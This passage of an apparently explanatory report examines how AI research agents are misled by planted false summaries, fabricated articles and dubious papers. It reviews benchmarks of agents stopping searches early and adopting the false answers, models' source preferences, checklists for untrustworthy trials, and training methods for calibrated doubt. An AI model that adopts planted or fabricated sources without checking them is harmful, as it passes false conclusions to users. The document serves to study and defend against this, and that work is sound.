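| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A model can't pass this test by distrusting everything, because a correct answer still requires the right supplier. The models had already shown that they could solve most of the tasks. GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every run, but it searched less when the false summary was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. The share of runs in which it found a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%.

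The researchers use a simple model to show why this is dangerous even for a capable agent. Suppose the agent needs m more searches to gather the records that refute the summary, and that before each one there is a probability s that it stops and accepts the summary's answer. Its chance of giving the false answer is then

1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent needs four searches and has a 30% chance of stopping before each, it is wrong 76% of the time. Cutting the chance of stopping to 10% lowers this to 34%. Allowing the agent more searches changes nothing, since it has already decided to stop. The formula describes a constructed case, and the researchers did not estimate s or m for any real model.

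Experiments with GPT-5.4 suggest that early stopping explains much of the failure. When the researchers gave the model all the records at once, along with the false summary, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. A few errors must have another cause, because in some runs the agent returned the false answer after retrieving a record that refuted it.

They also tested added instructions on GPT-5.4, which had got 12 tasks right without them. When told to verify its answer against the evidence and keep searching, it got 28 right. A second instruction warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the model to prefer the underlying records if they conflicted. With this instruction, it got 67 right. A third required at least two independent records behind any answer, and the model got 64 right. As the researchers acknowledge, the last two instructions hint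 at which documents may mislead, so these results show what GPT-5.4 can do when it knows what to distrust. An agent working from scientific papers could follow a similar rule by checking an abstract's claims against the trial registry and the reported data, as Aust and Weisshäupl did with the Frass trial.

GPT-5.4 often followed the false summary even when it appeared to come from an unreliable source. Among the tasks it had previously solved, it followed the summary in 84% when it looked like a trade-publication review, 83% when it looked like an official audit, and 54% when it looked like a hedged post on an anonymous forum.

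*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how an early document that supports one answer can lead an agent to write similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before it finds any counterevidence. The final report may then be one-sided even if each citation is accurate. For example, an agent that starts from the Frass abstract on homeopathy might go on to search for "homeopathy survival benefit" and never for criticism of the trial.

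### Which sources models prefer

In these experiments the unreliable source usually looked respectable, and models lean toward respectable sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured this preference with 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organizations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and both versions were about equally plausible. Thirteen open-weight models chose between them, first with no sources named and then with an invented source attached to each table. The paper measured a source's influence by how much it changed the probability that a model chose its version.

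All 13 models trusted information with a source more than information without one. Most ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media accounts last. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made only a slight difference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, found that agents prefer particular outlets even among sources of the same type, including in academic settings.

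Repetition overturned the ranking. When a social media account's table appeared twice, the models chose its version over the government's, even though the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence. Identical tables from two different accounts had much the same effect. But when a single table listed both accounts as its sources, the models mostly chose the government's version. They were responding more to repeated text than to the number of sources. Telling them to ignore repetition only partly helped. Fine-tuning a small model and instructing it to consider credibility cut the effect by up to 79%.

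This finding may matter more for scientific literature than the ranking of governments and newspapers. An agent's notes may repeat one result several times, as with copies of the Frass survival figures or mill papers made from one template. The effect may be weaker in agents than in a forced choice between two tables. In the MisKnow tests, extra documents barely affected the open-source agents, but going from one document to three raised Gemini Deep Research's adoption of false conclusions from 27% to 54%. An agent can reduce the risk by grouping its notes by underlying study before it writes, so that each study appears once.

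### From staged tests to real papers

The most obvious difference between these tests and real research is that the experimenters made up the facts. A model can't have prior information about an invented supplier or a fictional person's nationality, so it must rely on the documents. Models do have a good deal of prior information about homeopathy, and most current ones would probably treat the Frass trial with suspicion. The tests are a better guide to how models handle claims on which they have little prior information, such as the effect of one obscure gene on liver cancer. Paper mills tend to produce claims of that kind.

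Style and standing are also less useful for telling real papers apart. A planted document gained influence by looking like a research paper, but in a literature search nearly everything looks like one. Agents are left with the description of the method, which had more influence than anything else about the message in Pradhan and Goley's experiment. Giving weight to a good method is reasonable, but it means that a report describing a randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial starts with a large advantage, whether or not anyone ran the trial as described.

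Most dubious papers are also harder to catch than the sources in these tests. The flaws Pradhan and Goley tested were visible in the message itself, and DRNoise always supplied records that led to the true answer. But a competent fabricator reports consistent statistics, and often no other study of the question exists.

In the other direction, the tests exaggerate how often agents will be misled, because every run contained a false source. Suppose instead that a report depends on 20 papers, that each has a 3% chance of being dubious, and that the agent accepts a dubious finding 54.7% of the time, as in the MisKnow tests. The chance that it repeats at least one is

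1 − (1 − 0.03 × 0.547)^20 ≈ 28%

That figure is rough because the planted documents addressed the main question of each task, while most papers in a report support smaller points. It also treats the 20 papers as independent, but papers from the same mill are not. Nobody has measured the real rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that no current benchmark traces a claim from the report through the citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

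The models in most of these experiments are no longer the newest, and stronger ones may check more. Some evidence suggests that the problem has persisted through one upgrade. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and two other models on forecasting questions, with news archives as evidence. One fabricated article in a model's context reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed forecasts a third as often. Zhang and Stadie invented events that no other article could confirm or deny, so the models were in much the same position as a reader of a single unreplicated paper.

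Models identify flaws better when they judge each source separately, so an agent could screen sources before combining them. Zhang and Stadie tested a version of this in which a judge model removed passages it considered fabricated. The screening stopped a single fabricated article. But when asked directly whether a passage was fabricated, models said yes to the fabrication and to nearly half of the genuine news, so a "yes" had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The researchers then combined the screening with a second defense that splits the archive into parts and forecasts from each separately. On questions with no fabricated article, the combination discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of the decisions.

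## Judging one paper step by step

An agent can work through narrow questions about a paper, starting with those that take the least work, instead of asking a model outright whether the source is fabricated. It can check whether anyone has published a warning about the paper, whether the paper's numbers agree with each other, whether its claim contradicts established science or only lacks an explanation, and whether other groups have found the same thing with their own data. The agent then decides how much weight to give the paper and how to explain that to the reader. Only papers that a conclusion depends on need all of these steps, and the agent can stop once another answer wouldn't change how it uses the paper.

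A current dispute shows how the steps work. Since 2023, researchers have published more than a dozen conference papers and journal articles claiming that AI can tell a person's blood type from a fingerprint. Some reported accuracy above 90%, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (2026). One, published in December 2025 in the Elsevier journal *Franklin Open*, presented the method as a painless alternative to a blood test. Two researchers in Australia, the engineer Lars Kooijman and the psychologist Stephanie Summersby, want the papers retracted. Elsevier and the engineering society IEEE are looking into the complaint, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Neither had announced a result by November 26, 2026.

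### The record

At that point, a lookup of the *Franklin Open* paper's DOI would probably have found nothing, because publishers usually post a notice only when an inquiry ends. A web search for the topic would have found the Retraction Watch report at once. The agent therefore needs to look up the paper's status and search for criticism of it, including comments on PubPeer. The Problematic Paper Screener (PPS) can fill some gaps, because it lists expressions of concern and articles that the publisher EDP Sciences has retracted but that are missing from the Retraction Watch database and PubMed.

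An open investigation is much weaker evidence than a retraction, since the publisher may clear the paper. The complaint matters more, and an agent can check this one. Kooijman and Summersby say the fingerprints come from a collection with no blood-type records.

### The numbers

Besides the arithmetic checks described earlier, an agent can compare the sample in a paper's abstract with the one in its tables. Altayar, Alqaraleh and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Blood Banks*, studied the same question, although it is unclear whether the publishers' inquiries cover their paper. The abstract describes 200 people and reports no significant link between blood group and fingerprint pattern. The methods section describes inking all ten fingers of each person and drawing blood, which should give 2,000 prints. The dataset has about 6,000, which the paper attributes to repeated impressions.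 The results table divides them as follows:

| Blood group | A+ | A− | AB+ | AB− | B+ | B− | O+ | O− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints | 565 | 1,009 | 708 | 761 | 652 | 741 | 852 | 712 |

These counts add up to exactly 6,000. A person's ten fingers share one blood type, so if the researchers printed each finger equally often, every count should be a multiple of ten, but none is. About 54% of the prints belong to Rh-negative groups (those with a minus sign), but in one student survey that the team cites elsewhere, 93% of people were Rh-positive. The abstract also calls O+ the most common group, while the table has more prints from A−.

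The same table shows that a neural network classified 4,452 prints, or 74%, into the right group. That seems to conflict with the finding of no link, but both results could be correct because the network used whole images and the statistical test used only three pattern types.

A companion paper, *Predicting Blood Type* (Altayar, Alqaraleh and colleagues, 2025), describes the same dataset and also reports 200 people. Its methods section contains unfilled template instructions, such as "specify population details". The paper attributes its sample size to a power analysis, but *Revolutionizing Blood Banks* reports that no formal power analysis was done. These problems are good reasons not to rely on either paper, but they don't show how the mismatches arose.

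### The mechanism

Homeopathy contradicts well-tested chemistry, but a link between fingerprints and blood type would not contradict anything so basic. Genes influence both traits, and if ancestral groups differ in both, a mixed population could show a weak link without either trait causing the other. An agent should treat a weak link as merely unexplained.

Accuracy above 90% across eight blood groups is a much stronger claim. ABO and Rh types depend on genes on different chromosomes, and a person's fingers often have different patterns even though the person has only one blood type. The software would need to find a feature common to all ten fingers that also reveals two unrelated genes. Nothing known rules that out, but a starting chance of 1 in 100 seems generous.

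Assuming, as before, that 3% of studies come out positive even when the claim is false, one highly significant study would raise the chance that the claim is true to about 21%, and a second independent one would raise it to about 87%. A dozen independent studies would make the claim nearly certain, so the verdict depends on whether these studies are independent.

### Replication and the source of the data

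They are not independent. The papers used collections from Kaggle, a data-sharing platform owned by Google. For each image, Kooijman and Summersby computed a hash, a short code that is practically certain to differ between two files unless they are identical. More than 6,000 images matched files in SOCOFing, a public set of fingerprints. In *Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset*, Shehu, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues (2018) describe it as 6,000 prints from 600 African adults, labeled by gender, hand and finger. Vasile Palade, one of SOCOFing's creators, has confirmed that the team never recorded blood types.

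According to 自由時報, someone apparently used clustering software, which groups similar images, to sort the prints into eight sets, then labeled each set with a blood type. Some file names still contained the word "Cluster". A model trained on such labels can be very accurate just by learning how the software sorted the images, so its accuracy is no evidence that it can predict blood type. Kaggle has removed seven of the datasets.

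Sanivarapu Prasanth Vaidya, a lead author of the *Franklin Open* paper, acknowledged that the team had neither collected the prints nor tested anyone's blood. Phelan (2026) reports in *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* that Vaidya said they had used the dataset "in good faith" and had not known about its inaccuracies.

An agent could have become suspicious before anyone complained by asking who measured each quantity the paper relies on. The methods section would have led it to a Kaggle page, and a search for public sets of 6,000 fingerprints would have led it to the SOCOFing paper, which is a few pages long and lists every label. Only the hash comparison requires downloading the images.

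Phelan also describes a test on real blood samples. Physiologists at GMERS Medical College in Gujarat, India, compared the fingerprints and blood types of 224 people and found no correlation in men or women. That study is small, and it compared fingerprint patterns, so it can't rule out a subtle signal that only software would detect. Other small studies cited by Altayar and colleagues disagree with each other. One linked loops mostly with group O, and another with group B. Chance differences between small samples could easily produce such results.

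When agents search for replications, they also tend to treat a lack of support for a claim as evidence against it. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, built a test from 718 claims that expert-curated databases had accepted or rejected, such as whether one protein activates another. On 406 claims about proteins, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when it read a single reference abstract, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from a search instead. In both settings, this mistake led it to call too many claims refuted.

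Their own system stores each relevant fact with its source and records whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. It keeps searching until a separate judge rates the evidence sufficient. The system agreed with the experts on about 80% of the claims in one protein set and 78% in the other. OpenAI's Codex, a general-purpose agent, reached 86% and 74%, so repeated searching probably helps more than the particular design. An agent should keep "no independent study found" separate from "independent studies failed", because a failed study is evidence against a claim, while the lack of a replication is almost no evidence against a paper published last month.

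### Checklists for human reviewers

People who write systematic reviews have the same problem, and some have formal procedures for it. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has its reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias, for example by checking whether the trial assigned patients at random. According to training slides on Cochrane's site, many fake trials report sound methods and so pass this check. In one example, 3 of 5 trials later turned out to be fake, and in another, 8 of 26 shared identical or similar text. Cochrane's policy is to leave a study out until reviewers have resolved any serious concerns about its trustworthiness. Until then, reviewers list it as awaiting classification so readers can see it exists.

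The most developed tool for finding such trials is INSPECT-SR, by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025), in *INSPECT-SR*. It covers only randomized trials and has 21 checks in four domains. The guide to bayesma, a software package that implements the tool, gives the number in each:

| Domain | Checks | Closest step for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Post-publication notices | 3 | Looking up the record |
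| Conduct, governance and transparency | 5 | Comparing the paper with its registry entry |
| Text and figures | 2 | Looking for reused text and images |
| Discrepancies in results | 11 | Checking the numbers |

Reviewers grade each domain on a three-level scale of concern, and the worst grade becomes the overall judgment. No domain covers mechanism or replication. Reviewers compare trials when they pool them, but an agent judging one paper has to look for other trials itself.

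The developers started from a long list of checks, which grew to 116 after 71 people in 16 countries commented on it. *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks* (Wilkinson, 2024) describes a test of the checks on 95 trials from Cochrane reviews. The assessors had concerns about 32% of the trials, and dropping those would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with nothing to pool. The 22% is probably too high for reviews in general, because the test included only meta-analyses of five trials or fewer. Some checks proved impractical, and assessors misunderstood others. The assessors' concerns were unrelated to the trials' risk-of-bias ratings, which supports the warning in the slides. The developers then had experts vote on which checks to keep.

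Nobody knows how many of those concerns were justified. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, explain that there is no gold-standard test for a false trial, so INSPECT-SR can't serve as a diagnostic test for fraud. If 10% of the 95 trials were untrustworthy and the checks caught all of them, fewer than a third of the concerns would have been justified.

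There also seems to be no published figure for how often two reviewers reach the same judgment. Reviewers are unlikely to always agree, because many of the people consulted were unfamiliar with statistical checks. Developers who give the checklist to an agent can at least run the agent several times on the same trial to see whether the grade changes.

An earlier checklist combines its answers differently. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (2023) has 19 items, and it recommends a fuller investigation, including a look at the patient data, when most of the items raise major concerns. INSPECT-SR needs only one bad domain, so it can act on a single decisive fact, such as a retraction. However, the more checks a reviewer makes, the more likely a sound trial is to fail one. If each of 21 independent checks wrongly raised a concern about 2% of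 sound trials, the chance of at least one false concern would be

1 − 0.98^21 ≈ 35%

### Why clues do not simply multiply

Neither checklist multiplies likelihood ratios, and an agent usually shouldn't either. Multiplying is valid only if one clue doesn't make another more likely, both among dubious papers and among sound ones.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 papers are dubious. Stock phrases appear in 60% of the dubious papers and 20% of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A fashionable topic, such as one gene in one cancer, appears at the same rates. If the two clues are independent within each group, about 11 dubious papers and 39 sound ones have both, so a paper with both has a 22% chance of being dubious. But researchers on a fashionable topic tend to copy one another's phrases. In the extreme case, the two clues appear in the same papers, 18 dubious and 194 sound, and the chance is only 8.5%.

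The error grows with each added clue. Four clues with a ratio of 3 multiply to 81, which would raise the chance to 71%. If journal, country, topic and style all marked the same papers, it would still be 8.5%. The correct calculation for two clues is

combined ratio = ratio of the first × ratio of the second among papers that already show the first

The second factor is rarely available, because few studies report how clues overlap. An agent can instead group clues that probably share a cause and count only the strongest in each group. Inconsistent arithmetic and an image that also appears in an unrelated paper are less likely to share an innocent cause than style and topic are, so counting both is more reasonable.

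### Nationality and prestige

Some people think agents should consider the authors' country, because ignoring a real difference in base rates between countries makes an agent's probabilities less accurate. This argument is strongest for a competent fabrication, which passes every check, so the agent has only the base rate to go on.

But the gain is small. Even if the odds that a paper is dubious rose by a factor of 4.5 for China and India, as retraction rates do, the chance would go from 3% to only about 12%. That might justify another check, but not a warning to readers. If agents examined papers from those countries more closely, they would also find more faults there, which would seem to confirm the difference. Agents can avoid this by checking each paper according to how much the conclusion depends on it.

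Direct evidence can also make the country irrelevant. If an agent learns that nobody tested the blood of the people in a dataset, it knows the result is worthless whichever university trained the model. An author can also answer a criticism of the dataset, unlike one based on nationality.

Prestige has similar problems. The arsenic paper appeared in *Science*, and the agents tested with planted documents already gave too much credit to high-status institutions. But a documented failure at a particular journal, such as the retraction of hundreds of the journal's papers because of corrupted peer review, is evidence about how it handled its other papers from those years. Readers can also look it up.

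### Putting the verdict into words

The answers to these questions should determine how an agent uses the paper. It can use the paper without comment if it found no problem that bears on the claim. It should add a caveat if the paper is probably sound but limited, or has a minor problem. If a serious, specific problem is unresolved, it can describe the paper but give it no weight. It can exclude a paper that adds nothing reliable, as long as it gives the reason.

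All four cases come up if someone asks whether an app could read their blood type from a fingerprint:

| Treatment | Source | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Use without comment | Shehu and colleagues | "The SOCOFing collection has 6,000 fingerprints from 600 people, labeled by gender, hand and finger." |
| Use with a caveat | The GMERS study | "A study of 224 people found no link between fingerprint pattern and blood type. It was too small to rule out a weak link and did not test AI." |
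| Describe but give no weight | The *Franklin Open* paper | "A 2025 paper reported that AI can do this. Its blood-type labels came from a public dataset whose fingerprints reportedly match a collection with no blood-type records. As of November 26, 2026, the publisher was investigating. This answer does not rely on the result." |
| Exclude with a reason | Altayar and colleagues, *Predicting Blood Type* | "I left out a paper that also found no link, because its methods section contains unfilled template text." |

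The excluded paper's conclusion is probably right. An agent that checked only surprising claims would have cited the paper as evidence against the app, so its case would have rested partly on unreliable data.

None of the wordings mentions fraud. Kooijman and Summersby told Retraction Watch that the papers used "fake data" and were "produced under false pretence", but a researcher can download false labels without knowing it. If Vaidya's account is accurate, the team made a serious mistake by not asking where the blood types came from, but did not invent them. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* describes INSPECT-SR as assessing data "without assuming misconduct". Reviewers can apply it without proof of intent, which research agents have even less access to.

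If paper mills write only 3% of the literature, most papers that the paper-mill classifier flags are probably genuine, so false accusations would also be common. A human reviewer may make a false allegation of fraud in one report, but an agent can repeat it to everyone who asks about the topic, and other agents may later cite those reports as evidence.

A vague warning is hardly better. "This study has been questioned" could refer to anything from a spelling mistake to an invented trial, and the authors can't answer it. If the agent says that the fingerprints match SOCOFing, the reader can open the dataset's description and see which labels it has. The agent should link to that description and to the report of the investigation, and give the date it checked, because Elsevier could retract or clear the paper the following week.

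## Training agents to tell dubious papers from sound ones

A model that has never practiced checking a paper's numbers may skip that step even when its instructions describe it plainly, and ordinary training gives it little practice. Published statistics nearly always agree with each other, so a model can learn to predict published text without testing whether they do. Phrases such as "adjusted for reporting lag", however, do tend to appear in careful work. Pradhan and Goley suggest that this is why the models in their chat experiment favored an analyst who described a good method, yet gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones. The explanation fits their results, though they did not test it directly.

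### What ordinary post-training changes

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further in stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. Preference optimization trains it to favor the better-rated of two answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on problems with known solutions, such as mathematics questions, and reinforces whatever led to a correct answer.

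Pradhan and Goley ran their chat experiment on four versions of the open-weight model OLMo 3 from successive stages of training. For each version, they measured two gaps in the Source Preference Index, which shows how far the model followed the analyst.

| Stage | Gap between suitable and unsuitable methods | Gap between valid and impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
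| Preference optimization | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.0) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning (version 3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at telling a suitable method from irrelevant jargon but barely changed how it treated impossible numbers. Its discount for impossible results rose from 0.02 to 0.06. The rise is probably real, since the uncertainty range for the last stage runs from 0.04 to 0.09, but a discount of 0.06 is still close to none.

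The numbers in a mathematics problem are given as facts, so a model would gain nothing by questioning them. Pradhan and Goley propose training on tasks whose premises are sometimes false, but they did not run the experiment themselves.

### Pairs that differ only in validity

Such tasks need a safeguard against blanket distrust. Suppose a developer makes two copies of an abstract about 2,400 customer accounts. One gives a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 51%, and the other gives an impossible interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. The model sees one copy at a time and has to say whether the statistics are possible. Doubting every copy would make it right half the time, the same as trusting every copy. Both copies have the same topic, journal, style and country, so the model can do better only by checking the interval against the sample size.

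The messages in the chat experiment already have this form, but Pradhan and Goley used them only for testing. In the public-health version, the valid and impossible statistics differ by only two characters.

*FLAWS* (2025) shows how to make pairs from real papers in bulk. A language model picks out a paper's key claims and rewrites a passage to introduce an error that undermines one of them. The error must be conceptual, fit the surrounding text, and be detectable from the paper alone. From 623 papers, GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025. *FLAWS* is a benchmark, but the model returns the original passage, the altered one and an explanation, so each record has everything a training pair needs.

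Developers can also hold the evidence fixed and change what they tell the model about its source. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) did this in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. Their models receive a claim and several pieces of evidence, each labeled with the reliability of the website it came from, and return a verdict, a confidence level and a decision on whether to search for more evidence. Su and colleagues think a low reliability rating should reduce confidence and prompt a search, while the verdict should depend on what the evidence says.

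Researchers swapped the high and low labels on sources without changing the evidence. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 then changed 10.5% of its confident verdicts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it changed 15.0%, although the reward did not involve the labels. The training claims may have caused the increase, because every claim with a low-rated source happened to be false.

The researchers then showed the model each training claim twice, with the original and the swapped labels, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% on the main test and clearly lowered it in four of six settings. The model still adjusted its confidence to the labels, as intended. In the larger model, the method had no detectable effect (15.0% against 14.7%). Both runs were short, with 311 claims and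 25 training steps, so longer training might work better.

Rewarding the model for matching its confidence to the labels did not reduce the changed verdicts either. A prompt that stated the rule raised the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0% in the smaller trained model, mostly because the model switched to "not enough information". The prompt also advised against committing to a verdict when all the evidence was low-rated, so the model was partly following instructions.

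A research agent would need both kinds of pair. Its view of a result should stay the same when a famous university is swapped for an obscure one, but change when a possible interval is swapped for an impossible one. A retraction notice is also a label, but it applies to a particular paper rather than a whole website. If the training data treated retraction notices like website ratings, the agent could learn to keep its verdict on a paper after the journal retracts it.

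### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Right-or-wrong rewards also give a model no reason to admit doubt, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Scoring rules* fix this by grading the probability the model states. The most common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

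Suppose the true chance that a paper is dubious is p. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q². The average penalty is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model says. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so honesty is the best policy. If p is 0.3, then:

- reporting 0.3 costs 0.21
- reporting 0 costs 0.30
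- reporting 1 costs 0.70

Squaring the difference matters because a plain difference would teach the model to round its doubts down to zero. If the true probability is 0.3, reporting 0.3 would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 0 would bring only 0.30.

The Brier score also penalizes blanket distrust. In the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 30 of them dubious, an agent that assigns every paper a 100% chance of being dubious has an average penalty of 0.97. Always assigning 50% gives a penalty of 0.25, and always assigning 3% gives 0.0291. Agent A, which assigns about 45% to the papers it flags and 0.5% to the rest, gets 0.0186. Its advantage over the agent that always assigns 3% comes entirely from telling papers apart. A reward based only on calibration error would not reflect this advantage, because both agents are well calibrated.

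In this pile, always saying 0% gets a penalty of 0.0300, barely more than always saying 3%, the true rate. Training on a realistic mix would therefore do little to teach a model to look for the rare dubious paper. A developer can train on an equal mix of dubious and sound papers instead, but then has to correct the model's probabilities afterward. If the model gives a paper a 90% chance of being dubious on that mix, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the real odds of 30 to 970 gives a probability of about 22%.

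### Models trained on scoring rules

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier penalty to an ordinary reward for correct answers:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the model's stated confidence in its own answer. A model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero. An honest attempt with chance p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is never less than zero. Under the logarithmic score, another proper rule, the deliberate wrong answer still earns zero, but an honest answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

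Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each require two paragraphs to answer. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Training with the new reward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.50, the level of guessing, to 0.69. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning.

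This is the best evidence that training can teach a model when to doubt. But none of the paragraphs was false, so the model learned to notice when it had too little information, not when it had been misled.

Several later projects build on the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same kind of reward and also draws on the confidence that the model expresses while reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out a weakness in this training, which can only reinforce confidence levels that the model already produces. If a model's stated confidence is nearly always 95%, there is rarely a 30% to reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes taking the confidence from a separate readout instead of from the text the model writes.

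Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary when a yes-or-no question about a paper has a known answer, as it does in synthetic data. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that a developer can then train directly on the scoring rule and reach the same optimum with less noise. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) covers the case where the answer is unknown and a judge model with calibrated confidence supplies the reward. That would help with papers, since few come with known answers, but the researchers still needed some labeled examples to calibrate the judge.

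A research report contains many statements, so a single confidence for the whole report is of little use. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small models to give a confidence for each claim, and combined these confidences by taking either their product or their minimum. For ten independent claims at 95% each, the product is about 60% and the minimum is 95%.

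*LoVeC* (2025) also attaches a confidence to every statement in a long answer and rewards the model when that confidence matches the result of a fact check against supplied evidence. If the evidence included the Frass paper, the check would mark "homeopathy extended median survival to 435 days" as correct, and training would teach the model to give that claim high confidence. Scoring rules calibrate a model to whatever the labels measure, so labels that record only whether a source supports a claim can't teach the model whether the source is right.

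### Training on credibility labels

An older approach gives the model the credibility of each document and trains it to use that information. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) prepared about 15,000 examples in which every document was labeled as having high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labeled documents and the right answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They then fine-tuned smaller models to produce such explanations.

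One of their tests used 480 news quiz questions with real and fabricated articles. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.204 without labels, 0.315 with labels and 0.613 after the training. Labels without training had mixed effects on other models, raising ChatGPT's score from 0.231 to 0.408 but lowering that of the largest Llama 2 from 0.430 to 0.279.

The trained models had learned to use credibility labels but not to judge credibility themselves. The researchers marked every fabricated article as low, so a model could do well by following the labels. In the training data, the labels measured how well a document matched the question rather than how sound it was, so the Frass paper would have been labeled "high" for the family's question. *CrEst* (2025) tries to fill this gap by estimating credibility through weak supervision, which uses rough automatic signals in place of expert ratings.

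Credibility labels might also affect what a model learns during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements matching famous people to random aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. One tag appeared only on statements that agreed with the other training data, and the other only on statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new statements with one tag or the other, without any data to check them against, and it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

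The effect was small, but it grew with model size and with how consistently the tag predicted the truth. On one test, though, the model learned more from a tag it had never seen than from the reliable one. A developer could try tagging retracted papers this way throughout the training data. But the experiment also suggests that if text in the style of a journal article is usually accurate, a model could learn to absorb whatever is written in that style, including the output of paper mills.

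### Rewards for research agents

Developers who train research agents do reward good use of sources, but the rewards measure citation support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calculates its citation reward as

0.6 × citation quality + 0.4 × format

A judge model assesses quality by reading a statement with the cited snippet and deciding whether the snippet supports it fully, partly or not at all. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives extra reward for thorough reasoning, factual grounding and links between pieces of evidence, but only to runs that reach the right answer. *SOAR* (2026) requires the source an agent names to be the one it actually used.

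Like the citation tests described earlier, these rewards don't measure whether the source is sound, so an agent that cited Frass for the 435 days would earn the full reward. Rewards for correct final answers help somewhat, because an agent that relies on false documents will often answer wrongly. But they work only for questions with a known answer, and developers seldom build such questions around disputed papers.

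### What a retraction label teaches

Rewarding an agent for judging soundness requires examples of dubious and sound papers. Retraction records are an obvious source but an unreliable one, because journals retract few papers, often late and sometimes for reasons unrelated to the finding. Markowitz had two language models sort 16,663 retraction notices and found that only 1,540, about 9%, clearly described fraud. The rest gave other reasons or were too vague to classify.

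In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 biomedical articles, using only the title, abstract and details about authors, institutions and journal. About a quarter of the articles had been retracted, and these all got the same label, whatever the reason. The model also learned to explain its verdicts from explanations written by a larger model, which the researchers had told to make "a firm case" that each retracted article had problems. The larger model had seen only the abstract, so if a journal had retracted an article over a duplicated image, the explanation must have been a guess. Training on such guesses could teach a model to produce convincing accusations without evidence.

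On average, the model scored 76.2 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of retracted papers caught with the share of flags that are right. It scored 66.5 without ratings for the prestige of authors, institutions and journals. Using the ratings had a drawback, though, because a check for unequal treatment of similar articles found signs of bias against low-ranked journals in 46% of cases.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the bias with paired data, in which they reversed one reputation rating and kept the label the same. Cases of bias against low-ranked journals fell from 1,011 to 542, but cases against little-known authors rose from 166 to 231, and F1 fell to 69.0. If retracted papers are more common in low-ranked journals, some loss in F1 is unavoidable. The lost points came from knowledge of journals that provides little information about the paper itself.

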